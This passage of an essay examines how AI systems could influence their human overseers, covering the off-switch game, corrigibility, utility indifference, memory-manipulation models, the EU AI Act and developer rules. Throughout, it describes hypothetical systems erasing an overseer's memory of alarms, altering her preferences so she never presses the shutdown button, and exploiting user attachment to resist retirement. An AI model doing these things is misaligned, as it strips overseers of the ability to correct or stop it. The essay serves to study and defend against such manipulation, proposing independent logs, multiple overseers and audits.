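Companies often bring back products that customers miss, and this does not by itself show that the product subverted its makers' judgement. Coca-Cola, for example, restored its original recipe in 1985 after less than three months of complaints. OpenAI also had an ordinary commercial reason to listen to its users, because people were cancelling their subscriptions.

But OpenAI had a reason not to bring GPT-4o back. Wu notes that the company listed less "unhealthy" emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. It therefore restored a model it considered worse in this respect, partly because of people who relied on it. In November 2025 a member of its technical staff publicly called GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model", though this was one employee's opinion and he later deleted the post.

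*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports a researcher's warning that a model optimised for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its retirement. This could happen without the model trying to protect itself, and there is no evidence that GPT-4o tried. OpenAI chose how to train it, and users became attached to it. Their opposition could still affect the developer's decision much as a deliberate attempt by the model would, and a system that did aim to stay in use would have a reason to encourage that attachment.

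Pressure from users delayed GPT-4o's retirement but didn't prevent it. It probably had a more lasting effect on later models. OpenAI says that feedback from people who wanted GPT-4o back "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, including their personality, and that users can now adjust how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT is. This is how product development should work if the protesters were right about what helped them. But if using GPT-4o had led them to want flattery, retiring it didn't remove its influence, because OpenAI had already used their preferences to design its successors.

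Most ChatGPT users are entitled to say what they would like to use and, unlike the night reviewer, have no duty to watch the system for anybody else. If her company considered replacing the AI system after she had worked with it for a year, her manager would naturally ask her opinion first, because she would know better than anyone what it was useful for. But someone who hadn't worked with it should decide whether it was safe to keep.

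Giving users notice would probably reduce the pressure, since much of the anger in August was about having no choice. It would also give them time to move their work and say goodbye, which seems reasonable. But a developer that discovers a serious danger can't keep the system running for two more weeks to honor a promise of "plenty of notice". It should tell users from the start that the promise covers only planned retirements, not emergencies.

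## A shutdown button held by a person the system could change

OpenAI could shut down GPT-4o even if its users objected, because the users didn't control its servers. A more capable system might be able to avoid shutdown by altering the memories or preferences of the person who controls the switch. Researchers have spent more than a decade trying to design a system that wouldn't interfere with its off switch, but much of their work assumes that the values of the person holding the switch are fixed.

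### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that tries to do what is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. The robot can carry out its plan without letting her stop it, switch itself off, or tell her the plan and wait. If it waits, she either lets the plan go ahead or switches the robot off, which is worth 0 to her.

Suppose the plan is worth either +10 or −10 to her, and the robot thinks these are equally likely. Acting at once is worth 0 on average, and so is switching itself off. But if the robot waits, and she knows what the plan is worth and chooses rationally, she will allow a good plan and stop a bad one. Waiting is therefore worth

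$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times 10+\tfrac{1}{2}\times 0=5$$

If the human presses the switch, the robot learns that its plan was bad. So the robot does best by leaving the switch alone, even though nobody programmed it to value the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human is rational, waiting for her decision is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the plan could turn out well or badly.

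The robot has to allow for human mistakes. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch. Suppose the robot is 90 percent sure that its plan is good, and acting at once is worth 8. Waiting for the human to decide is worth 9 if she is never wrong, 8.5 if she is wrong 5 percent of the time, and 8 if she is wrong 10 percent of the time. With these payoffs, the robot should consult her only if she is less likely to be wrong than it is.

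*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result for a game in which the human first tells the robot something about her preferences. A robot facing a fully rational human never disables the switch, but if her rationality is limited, it leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain about what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find, however, that a robot with more uncertainty than its evidence justifies is less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from, so designers can't simply make the robot as uncertain as possible.

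### Adding a way to change the human

In the original game, the robot can get around the switch by any means, which could include interfering with the human, but her values never change, so it makes no difference whether she likes the plan afterwards. The game changes considerably if the robot can also alter her so that she never objects and values any plan at +10, an option Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't consider.

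| What the robot does | Worth by her original values | Worth by the values she ends up with |
|---|---|---|
| Acts at once | 0 | 0 |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Tells her and waits | 5 | 5 |
| Alters her, then acts | 0 | 10 |

By her original values, altering her is no better than acting at once, because a bad plan goes ahead as often as a good one, so the robot should wait. But if her altered approval counts, altering her is worth twice as much as waiting. It is also worth more than perfect knowledge, since a robot that always knew whether its plan was good would average only 5 without changing her.

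The robot may be unsure which values count. If it assigns probability $p$ to the altered ones counting, altering her is worth $10p$, so it will alter her whenever $p$ is above one half. The uncertainty that protects the switch in the original game therefore doesn't necessarily protect the person. Somebody has to choose whose judgement the robot should serve, and the same choice determines whether Bob becomes a conspiracy theorist.

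A robot that serves her original values has no reason to damage her judgement deliberately, because her judgement gives it useful information. It might still do so by accident, for example by writing reports that distort her memory. She would then make more mistakes, and the robot would have less reason to consult her.

The game also allows only one decision, so it can't capture the slow influence of a year of conversations. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* leaves a version with repeated exchanges for later work. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that this omission is serious, because a system built to satisfy people's intentions will tend to change those intentions. In their simulations, AI systems drastically changed people's values even when they had ten to a hundred times less influence than everything else in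 those people's lives. The simulations show that a small, steady influence can matter, though they are too simple to show that this would happen to a real overseer.

Mitelut and colleagues want AI systems to treat preserving people's control over their future as a separate goal, and to do more of the evaluation of whether they have met that goal. That may be sensible when nobody else can predict the effects, but the night reviewer's employer couldn't let the system she oversees decide whether it had influenced her too much.

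### Building a system that accepts correction

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls a system *corrigible* if it tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to correct it. The system must let them change it or turn it off. It must also not try to manipulate or deceive them, a rule that protects the overseer as well as the shutdown button. It should repair broken safety measures, or at least report them, and any new systems it creates must be corrigible too.

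Soares and colleagues think that penalising manipulation would fail to enforce the ban, because a system that still gains from misleading its programmers will look for methods that the penalty's definition doesn't cover. A penalty for lying to the night reviewer, for instance, might not stop the system from exhausting her with alarms that are true but trivial. They would rather build a system that has nothing to gain from misleading its programmers.

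In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined someone ready to blow up an AI if it misbehaved. He noted that the AI could respond by taking control of the explosives, the detonators or "the human who will press the button". He proposed removing the AI's gain from doing so by making it indifferent to whether the person presses the button.

In the version that Soares and colleagues study, $U_N$ is the system's score for its normal work and $U_S$ is its score for shutting down properly. If nobody presses the button, the system gets $U_N$. If somebody does, it gets $U_S+f$, where

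$$f=E[U_N\mid\text{not pressed}]-E[U_S\mid\text{pressed}]$$

$E$ means the average score the system expects, given the action it is considering. If it expects 10 from working and 2 from shutting down, $f$ is 8, so it expects 10 in total whether or not anyone presses the button. Without this adjustment, a low score for shutting down would reward the system for keeping people away from the button, and a high score would reward it for getting them to press it.

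Utility indifference solves part of the problem. A system designed this way shuts down when somebody presses the button, and it won't sacrifice any of its normal work to make a press more or less likely. For example, it wouldn't take an hour away from that work to talk the reviewer out of pressing the button.

But an indifferent system has no reason to keep the button working either. Soares and colleagues describe a system that writes software for heavy machinery and won't make even a small effort to ensure the machinery stops when someone presses the button. Likewise, if the quickest way to finish a task happens to ruin the memory of the person holding the button, the system has no reason to choose a slower way.

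The system can even gain by changing the reviewer. The formula makes it plan as though nobody will press the button, so it benefits if she presses only after bad results. Suppose its work is worth 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If she would press the button only after heads, the system expects 0, because the button stays unpressed only after tails. Altering her so that she never presses raises that expectation to 5, and altering her so that she presses only after tails raises it to 10. Soares and colleagues illustrate this with a mechanical arm that presses the button, and warn that a system could have an incentive to "modify the programmers" for the same reason.

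Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, describe a later method, *causal indifference*, which gives a system reason to prepare for shutdown and to avoid creating other systems that ignore the button. It still gives the system no reason to inform the human properly. They propose three conditions that together cover more of the problem:

- The system is *obedient* if it shuts down whenever the human asks.
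- The human is *vigilant* if she asks whenever shutting down would be better on average than continuing, given what she knows. The system has to ensure that she is.
- The system is *cautious* if shutting it down would do no harm on average, so that it can't stay on by making itself indispensable.

They prove that a system meeting all three conditions does the human no harm on average. But they acknowledge that it could still manipulate her mood or preferences if it did enough good at the same time. For example, it might cure cancer while manipulating her into giving it more computing power.

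The definition of vigilance also seems not to account for erased memories. Suppose the system does good work on nine nights out of ten and copies files on the tenth, then erases the reviewer's memory of the alarm. She only ever knows that she remembers no alarm, and letting such a system run is better on average. So she counts as vigilant even if she never asks for a shutdown.

In *Shutdown seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose giving a system the goal of being shut down, so that it would press its own off button if it gained access to it. Soares and colleagues object that such a system might manipulate people into pressing the button, or do something harmful to make them press it. Goldstein and Robinson think this problem is less serious than it looks. Manipulating an overseer into stopping a system is usually safer than manipulating her into leaving it on, provided the system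 doesn't cause damage to frighten her into stopping it.

### Asking a judge who may have changed

None of these designs reliably protects the overseer's judgement, so her employer needs some way to tell whether it has changed. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a similar problem with cameras. An AI system guards a diamond, and people choose among its plans by looking at the camera footage it predicts. A plan might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage would still look fine. The paper's aim is to train the system to answer honestly when asked whether the diamond is really there.

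They doubt that such questions would reveal subtle manipulation of the people themselves. They imagine a man who watches a ten-second advertisement chosen by a brilliant marketer. Five years later he decides to devote his time to making paperclips, and he finds nothing wrong with his reasoning when he looks back over it.

Their tentative answer is to consider all the other advertisements he might have watched, which would have seemed equally harmless to him beforehand. After almost all of them, he would have no interest in filling his life with paperclips, so the one version of him who loves them should carry little weight. They also suggest that the person judging a possible future shouldn't be one of the people living in it, because otherwise a system could get a better verdict by making those people easy to please.

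For the night reviewer, this would mean comparing her actual year with other possible years that would have looked just as ordinary to her at the start. If she stops minding copied files only in the years when the system writes her reports, her employer should worry. But someone has to work out what would have happened in those other years, probably with an AI system's help. Christiano and colleagues say that such questions may be harder than those about the diamond.

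An unusual opinion may also be correct. Christiano and colleagues point out that if most possible atmospheres would slowly drive people mad, sane people breathing normal air would look like the exception. Likewise, the reviewer might learn from one lucky conversation that an alarm is faulty, while most other versions of her would never find out. Her employer would have to consider her reason for the opinion as well as how rare the opinion was.

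### What an overseer's approval is worth

Suppose a company tests 1,000 AI systems, of which 200 are bad. Its overseer approves 95 percent of the good ones and 10 percent of the bad ones, or 760 good systems and 20 bad ones. Her approval is strong evidence that a system is good, since only 2.6 percent of the systems she approves are bad, compared with 20 percent of all those tested.

Now suppose half of the bad systems successfully alter her, and she approves every one that does. She approves those 100, as well as 10 of the other 100 bad systems.

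| Share of bad systems that alter her | Good systems approved | Bad systems approved | Chance that an approved system is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 760 | 20 | 2.6% |
| Half | 760 | 110 | 12.6% |
| All | 760 | 200 | 20.8% |

If every bad system alters the person holding the shutdown button, she no longer rejects any bad systems, but she still rejects 40 good ones by mistake. A system she approves is therefore slightly more likely to be bad than one that nobody has tested. She may still be as careful, sincere and sure of her judgment as she was before.

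A system can make her approval less valuable without altering anyone. Suppose no bad system has ever used this ability, but the company can't tell and thinks one in ten of them may have. The company would then estimate a 4.8 percent chance that an approved system is bad, although the real share of bad systems among those she approved is still 2.6 percent.

Unfortunately, this also makes a good system with the same ability harder to trust. If a student has a key to the room where the exam papers are kept, the university can't rely on his results as much, even if he has never used the key. Promising not to use it wouldn't help much, but giving it back before the exam would, and so would a reliable record of who had opened the door.

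### Can she correct for it?

An overseer who knows that the system may affect her memory could correct for this. Leung (2026), in *Memory Manipulation*, studies a person who does so perfectly. A manipulator makes some of the person's memories easier to recall and others harder. He knows exactly how the odds of recall have changed but not what he has forgotten, and he updates his beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence.

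Leung proves that manipulation can't change what such a person believes on average. An example with invented numbers shows why. The night reviewer has seen one incident, and the system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. There is an 80 percent chance that the incident was reassuring if the system is safe, and the same chance that it was alarming if the system is unsafe. Normally she would recall either kind 55 percent of the time. The system raises this to 90 percent for a reassuring incident and lowers it to 20 percent for an alarming one.

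| What she recalls | How often, normally | How often, with manipulation | Her belief that the system is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reassuring incident | 27.5% | 45% | 80% either way |
| An alarming incident | 27.5% | 10% | 20% either way |
| Nothing | 45% | 45% | 50% normally, 27% with manipulation |

She now becomes suspicious when she recalls nothing, because she knows she would probably have remembered a reassuring incident. This suspicion exactly offsets the effect of recalling such incidents more often, so her average belief stays at 50 percent. Leung shows that manipulation generally backfires like this on people with few memories.

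The system can still gain from manipulation. Suppose the reviewer leaves a system running only if she is at least 75 percent sure that it is safe. Manipulation raises an unsafe system's chance of passing from 11 percent to 18 percent. She passes more systems overall, but her beliefs are as accurate as before, since with or without manipulation, one in five of the systems she passes is unsafe.

With many memories, the correction can fail. Suppose an unsafe system has been involved in 20 reassuring incidents and 80 alarming ones. At the same recall rates, the reviewer remembers about 18 reassuring incidents and 16 alarming ones. She still corrects for what she may have forgotten, but she bases the correction on how many incidents she expected. If there were far more, her biased memories can outweigh the correction, and Leung shows that the reviewer can become almost certain that an unsafe system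 is safe.

This result depends on her not knowing how many incidents there were. If someone told her there had been 100, she would notice that she remembered only about 34, when a safe system using the same trick would have left her with about 76. So even a count from an independent record could expose the manipulation. Leung's result also depends on how the number of memories varies between people. Under some other assumptions, each memory a person recalls makes him suspect he has forgotten more, and his correction grows.

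The person Leung describes is much better protected than a real overseer. He knows precisely how his recall has changed, and the manipulator can neither give him false memories nor change what he wants. In the road-sign experiment, readers who knew that an AI had written the summary still got the sign wrong about as often as the others. Someone who is only generally suspicious doesn't know which memory to correct, or by how much. A reviewer who is too suspicious could also reject every good system.

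A stricter overseer may not help either. Leung also models a politician who can either show a voter evidence or influence what she recalls, but not both. If the voter demands near certainty before she will support him, he always influences her memory, because a single piece of evidence could never persuade her. An employer who wants a strict overseer should therefore require the system to disclose its evidence rather than let it choose.

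### Independent records

A log that the system can't reach would let the company check what the reviewer remembers. In the example with 1,000 systems, suppose half of the bad ones alter her and the log exposes 80 percent of these alterations, with no false alarms. If the company rejects every system it catches, the chance that an approved system is bad falls from 12.6 percent to 3.8 percent.

The record helps only if the system can't change it and if it contains the events that matter. A printout of copied files won't show that the system spent three months persuading the reviewer that copying is harmless, so the company would also need to record their conversations. Somebody whom the system hasn't influenced has to read the record and be able to act on it. (The isolated forearm technique works only because somebody other than the patient sees her squeeze.)

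Christiano and colleagues think it is good to have many independent sensors, including cameras that watch each other, but they don't want to rely on them because a sufficiently capable system might fool them all. They also think it is dangerous to keep adding sensors while the system keeps looking for ways past them. These concerns are a good reason to keep working on the system's design, but they don't justify going without a log at a company that already runs such a system.

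The company also needs a record of the reviewer's standards in case her preferences change. Before her first shift, she could help write down which kinds of copying should lead to a shutdown and what somebody must find out before a restart. If she later wants to relax the rule, she should have to explain to someone else what she has learned. This won't cover every situation, and she will sometimes be right to change her mind, but she won't be able to change the standard unnoticed.

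### More than one overseer

Suppose the company approves a system only if several overseers all agree. Each of them makes mistakes as often as the original reviewer, but they don't tend to make the same ones. The table gives the chance that an approved system is bad.

| Overseers | No one altered | Each overseer altered half the time, independently | All altered together half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
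| 1 | 2.6% | 12.6% | 12.6% |
| 2 | 0.3% | 7.7% | 12.3% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 4.6% | 12.7% |

More overseers help a lot if the system has to succeed with each of them separately, but hardly at all if a method that works on one works on everyone. The third overseer even makes the result in the last column slightly worse, because she rejects a few more good systems and almost no more bad ones. Three reviewers who read the same AI-written summary every morning may work more like one overseer than three separate ones.

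The company should therefore have its overseers interact with the system in ways that differ from one another as much as possible. One could work with it every night, another could see only the raw log, and the third could be replaced each month by someone from another department. Rotation helps if influence builds slowly. It helps much less if the system can change someone's mind in one conversation, and a new overseer may miss things an experienced one would notice.

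Any one overseer should be able to stop the system, but restarting it should require all of them to agree. An overseer who has forgotten the alarm then can't restart the system by herself, as the night reviewer in effect did when she told the day manager she saw no reason not to restart it. The rule also makes it easier for a manipulated overseer to stop a good system, which could be serious if the system runs a hospital. The company would need a safe way to manage without the system for a while.

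### Outside review

Reviewers from outside the company can judge the system without having worked beside it. This resembles Christiano and colleagues' suggestion that the person who judges a possible future shouldn't be living in it. Outsiders are also less likely to depend on the system for income or companionship.

Outside inspectors can still be misled. If the system writes their briefing, it can influence them before they begin. They need direct access to the records, the skill to understand them, and the authority to keep the system switched off when the company disagrees. They also need to arrive in time. Quarterly inspections might reveal that the night reviewer's memories or preferences have changed, but they won't stop a leak of files already under way.

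An outside auditor could test the overseer as well as the system. The auditor could occasionally add a staged incident to the night's log, such as forty copied files, and see whether the overseer still objects. If she objected last year and doesn't now, the auditor should find out why before anyone relies on her approval again. But the test works only if the system can't tell which incidents are staged. If it can, it could change how she responds to real incidents while leaving her able to catch the staged ones.

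## Rules against manipulation, and the problem of defining it

An employer could take all these precautions voluntarily, but the law can also require some of them. The main example is the European Union's AI Act of 2024. Article 5 bans several uses of AI, including harmful manipulation, and Article 14 requires human oversight of systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The ban has applied since February 2025, but the oversight rules won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

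### What the EU bans

The Act doesn't define manipulation. Most of the detail comes from the European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* (2025), which aren't binding. On the Commission's reading, Article 5(1)(a) bans a practice only if it meets four conditions:

1. Somebody supplies an AI system in the EU, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
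3. The aim or effect of these techniques is to distort people's behaviour substantially. They must make people appreciably less able to reach an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to them or to someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

A *subliminal* technique influences people without their noticing, for example by showing an image too briefly to see. A *manipulative* technique undermines people's autonomy, often by exploiting a bias or weakness. A *deceptive* technique gives people false or misleading information.

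The Commission doesn't require that anybody meant to manipulate, although the word "purposefully" suggests otherwise. It accepts that a system may learn manipulation from its training data, or because manipulation gets better human feedback. The chatbot that praised the pharmacist's plan to sell medicine for lottery tickets had learned in this way. The Commission does exempt "merely incidental" behaviour, provided the supplier has taken appropriate steps to prevent harm, but incidental manipulation may be hard to distinguish from learned manipulation.

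In one of the Commission's examples of deception, a system evades oversight by learning to recognise when somebody is evaluating it, behaving well until the evaluation ends, and then going back to what it was doing. The ban may cover this if significant harm is reasonably likely. A chatbot that only gets facts wrong may fall outside the ban, especially if the supplier has warned users about errors. So the ban probably wouldn't cover a summary that left out a car accident by mistake, even if the summary changed what a witness remembered.

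The ban seems to apply if the system erases the night reviewer's memory of the alarm, she then lets it restart, and it leaks customers' bank details. The erasure influences her in a way she can't notice, and she can't make an informed decision about restarting the system. The Commission's account of an informed decision includes knowing how the system might affect one's own behaviour.

The requirement of harm leaves a gap, though. If the system erases an evening from her memory and nothing bad is likely to follow, someone has wronged her but the ban doesn't apply. The harm must also come from what she does as a result, so losing the memory isn't enough. Changing her preferences raises the same problem, since she might stop minding copied files months before an alarm gives her a chance to act differently. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, urged lawmakers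 to extend "behaviour" to include preferences, because preferences and behaviour influence each other. The final text still mentions only behaviour, although the Commission treats interference with people's opinions and beliefs as a sign that their decisions were impaired.

Regulators will usually ask how a technique would affect an average member of the group it targets. That test could miss a chatbot that manipulates only two users in a hundred, so it helps that the Commission also lets regulators consider a particular person when the manipulation is personalised. A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Partly because the fines are large, the Commission thinks regulators should interpret the bans narrowly.

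### Brain interfaces and consent

According to Recital 29 in the Act's preamble, brain interfaces and virtual reality could make manipulation easier because they give greater control over the stimuli people receive. The recital also covers techniques that people know about but can't resist, so warning the reviewer wouldn't necessarily make it lawful to manipulate her.

The wording fits a headset that shows someone images better than a device that changes a memory directly. The Commission's example is a game that secretly trains a player's brain to reveal information such as her bank details, which extracts information without altering what is in her mind. The ban could still cover a memory-editing device, since the recital mentions interfaces only as an example. Elizalde Carranza's *Neurotechnologies in the AI Act* considers how the Act's bans might apply to devices that stimulate the brain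 as well as those that read it.

Consent can exempt a technique from the ban. The Commission gives the example of an app that uses subliminal techniques to teach people a language faster. It doesn't consider the app manipulative if users are told what it does and freely agree to use it. Similarly, doctors may use such techniques in treatment if they follow the law and medical standards, including getting explicit consent from the patient or their legal representative.

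In another of the Commission's examples, a therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. The Commission considers significant harm unlikely because the health benefits outweigh the temporary discomfort, and it doesn't mention whether the smokers agreed to the technique. This is a sensible reading of a law against *harmful* manipulation, but most people don't think a good prediction about someone's welfare can replace their permission. A practice can therefore fall outside this ban and still wrong the person, though other laws, such as those on data protection, may forbid it.

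The Commission treats a person's free and informed agreement as evidence that nobody manipulated her, which could also leave other people unprotected. Suppose the reviewer who saw the film of a murder agrees to have the memory removed, after the system has honestly explained everything. If her agreement means that the technique wasn't manipulative, the ban doesn't apply, even if the website's users suffer because she has forgotten the system's mistake. A court might disagree, since the Commission says only that consent matters "in certain cases". The guidelines don't explain how a regulator should find out that a system had influenced someone before she agreed.

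### Human oversight from December 2027

Article 14 and the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in July 2026 the EU postponed them. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. The stand-alone systems include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The amendment left the ban on manipulation in place.

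Under Article 14, suppliers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse it;
- stop the system safely, with a button or something similar.

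Companies that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The systems must also log events automatically.

Article 14 doesn't mention an overseer whose memory has changed. The best argument that it still covers her is that a system can't be open to effective oversight if it erases alarms from its overseer's memory. She might notice an alarm and press the stop button, but she can't make sure the system stays off if she no longer remembers the alarm. A supplier that knew its system erased these memories could hardly claim to have met the oversight requirement.

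Article 14's requirements are less clear when the change is gradual or accidental. The supplier has to give the overseer the means to observe, judge and intervene, but the article doesn't require anyone to check a year later whether her memories or standards have shifted. The closest provision, on automation bias, covers only her awareness of the bias, and in the road-sign experiment, people who knew that an AI had written the summary were misled about as often as those who didn't.

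Other parts of the Act could help. For some systems that identify people remotely, such as by their faces, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This would be a safeguard if an AI had altered the memories or preferences of one of them, but the Act doesn't require it for most other high-risk systems. The logs would also help if somebody kept them where the system couldn't change them.

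Article 14 may not protect the night reviewer. It applies only to high-risk AI systems, which are those that fall into one of the Act's categories, such as deciding whom to hire or controlling a safety component. A system that does routine office work overnight isn't high-risk merely because it could cause trouble. If the reviewer's company uses the system only for work outside those categories, Article 14 doesn't require it to have a reviewer.

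### Rights over one's own mind

The AI Act regulates AI systems, while supporters of *neurorights* want to protect people's brains and minds directly. Guevara and Muñoz discuss two such rights that bear on memory. A right to *mental integrity* would protect the mind from harm, and a right to *personal identity* would protect someone's sense of being the same person over time.

Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to require that science and technology respect people's physical and mental integrity. The amendment also requires lawmakers to give special protection to brain activity and information obtained from it. In 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ordered the American company Emotiv to delete brain data it had collected from a former senator through a headset. That case was about reading the brain, so it doesn't settle how the amendment would apply to a system that changed someone's memory.

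In November 2025 the member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology. It calls for explicit consent, advises against using the technology on children except for treatment, and warns against using it to monitor employees' productivity. The recommendation is not legally binding, but it could influence the laws governments write.

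Guevara and Muñoz argue that the neurorights debate focuses too narrowly on the brain when it deals with memory. They cite evidence that breathing, gestures, heartbeat and stress hormones affect what people remember. According to the *sensorimotor* theory of memory, recalling an event partly involves reliving the bodily experience of it, so changing the body can change the memory. They want the law to protect the whole person, including her body, surroundings and life history. They also think treatment and enhancement need different standards of consent, because a patient may reasonably accept more risk to get better.

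The legal conclusion doesn't depend on how far the body stores memories rather than influencing them, which is still uncertain. A misleading summary can change a person's memory without any device touching her brain, and a law that protected only brain activity from technology might not cover it. A right to mental integrity could cover it, but a court would then have to decide which summaries violate that right. People constantly change one another's memories and identities, often just by talking, so no one could respect a right against all such changes.

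### What developers tell their systems

AI companies have their own rules. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for Claude, which describes how it wants the chatbot to behave. Anthropic says Claude shouldn't exploit people's psychological weaknesses or bypass their rational agency, and should appeal to their emotions only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. It suggests that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. Anthropic also tells Claude not to deceive or manipulate those responsible for it, or undermine their ability to correct it or shut it down.

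The disclosure test would catch a system that wrote a soothing report to keep the night reviewer from switching it off. It would work less well on a system that had come to treat its influence as kind. The therapy chatbot that reasoned before answering almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user. A system like that might disclose what it was doing without discomfort.

OpenAI's Model Spec says that a model shouldn't steer users in pursuit of an agenda of its own, whether by psychological manipulation, by hiding relevant facts or by emphasising some viewpoints over others. It also says that a model shouldn't treat avoiding shutdown as a goal. OpenAI has a separate rule against sycophancy, which it needs because a chatbot can influence people badly without an agenda, as GPT-4o did when it told users what they wanted to hear. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the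 dangerous capabilities it tracks under its Preparedness Framework and left the subject to the Model Spec and its usage policies.

In September 2025, Google DeepMind added "harmful manipulation" to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out when a model becomes dangerous enough to need extra protection. The new threshold covers models that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. It concerns what a model could do to a large number of people, whereas Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules describe how a model should treat each person it talks to.

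All these rules state what the companies want, which isn't evidence that their systems comply. They also rely on ideas such as bypassing someone's rational agency but don't define exactly where that starts, though this may be unavoidable.

### Is there a line between counsel and manipulation?

In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Steven Byrnes argues that nobody has found a definition that separates good counsel from manipulation and would be useful for designing AI. He suspects there isn't one. When somebody tricks a man into pressing a button, we attribute the act to the trickster's will rather than the man's. Byrnes thinks this depends on imagining free will as a force with no earlier cause, when in reality everything a person wants results from their biology, their circumstances and the people they have met, and a system that understood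 them well enough could trace how.

Whether people call something manipulation also depends partly on whether they approve of it. They may use the word for a technique they would call advice or inspiration if the conversation seemed to have done someone good. Byrnes worries that an AI with a goal of its own would do the same, gradually changing what people want while describing this to itself as helpful advice.

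He goes through the main alternatives in research on AI.

In 2024, Max Harms proposed a stopgap: compare what a person wants with what she would want if the AI did nothing, and penalize the AI for any difference. He acknowledged that this would discourage an AI from doing anything that changes people's values, even discussing the history of philosophy. Byrnes adds that a plain fact can change what someone wants. If a system tells the night reviewer that an alarm comes from a faulty sensor, she will stop caring about that alarm, as she should.

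One definition of manipulation depends on what a person would conclude after **ideal reflection**, with unlimited time and good conditions. An AI counsels her if it moves her towards those conclusions and manipulates her if it moves her away from them. This definition handles the faulty sensor example well. But a real person given unlimited time might go mad or settle on something false, and different versions of the ideal conditions might lead her to different conclusions. An AI that served her ideal conclusions might also refuse to obey her now. Byrnes considers the idea worth pursuing but doesn't know how to train an AI to follow it.

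One option is to make the AI indifferent to what a person concludes, so that it provides information without caring what she ends up wanting. Byrnes thinks this fits people's intuitions well, but he objects that good teaching requires a teacher who cares whether the pupil understands. An AI that explains a surprising discovery has to notice where the listener is confused and find a better way to explain it. It is then trying to change what she believes, and that affects what she wants.

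Limiting an AI's impact might prevent it from changing what somebody wants, because such changes have unusually large effects. But good advice can have equally large effects, so the limit might block that too.

The objection to indifference seems weaker for an overseer than for a student. The night reviewer needs to understand what the system did, and a system could aim to help her understand without aiming to influence whether she switches it off. These aims are hard to separate when her decision depends on one belief, such as whether the outside server is a backup. Her employer could reduce the problem by having a different system explain the log, one that isn't rewarded for keeping the first system running.

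Byrnes also considers letting an AI learn people's overall sense of which interactions are good or bad, without defining manipulation. He doubts this would keep working, because the AI could slowly shift that sense too.

In a comment on the post, another researcher offers a reason to think a definition exists. A very intelligent system presumably solves large problems by dividing them among its parts. If each part could improve its own results by taking over the others, the system would never finish anything complicated. Since capable minds do finish things, their parts must have some way of working together without manipulating each other, and people might be able to discover it and apply it to AI. Byrnes replies that human minds don't really have such separate parts. Someone working out how to dry a sweater before a party still has looking nice at the party in the back of her mind, so she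 rules out methods that would shrink it. The commenter's argument gives some reason to keep looking for a definition but, as the commenter admits, doesn't provide one.

### When a short conversation is enough

Armstrong's *New circumstances, new values?* gives a reason to doubt that people who can't define manipulation could still recognise it by how it looks. Almost everyone thinks a pleasant ten-minute conversation with someone they disagree with is harmless, and almost everyone objects to brainwashing people into obedience. Armstrong asks what we should say if an AI could use such a conversation to brainwash someone into obedience. Our approval of short conversations probably depends on the fact that no human can rewrite most people's goals in ten minutes.

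Nobody has shown that an AI can do this either, but conversations with AI can change people's opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had 76,977 people talk to 19 language models about 707 political issues. Training a model to persuade increased its effect by up to 51 percent, and instructing it to use a better strategy increased it by up to 27 percent. These figures are relative increases in effect, not the share of people who changed their minds. Tailoring the argument to the individual made much less difference. The most successful approach was to fill the conversation with information, but the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

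This makes it harder to distinguish counsel from manipulation. The persuasive models mostly gave people facts and reasons, as a good adviser does. Someone reading a transcript would have to check each claim to see whether a model had informed the person or misled her, and even a conversation containing only true statements could mislead her by leaving things out.

The experiments don't show that AI can do what Armstrong describes. Changing someone's opinion about a policy is far from making them obedient, and participants in an experiment have little reason to resist. An overseer who expects the system to argue for itself may be harder to persuade, but she will also talk to it for much longer.

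### Asking people how they want to change

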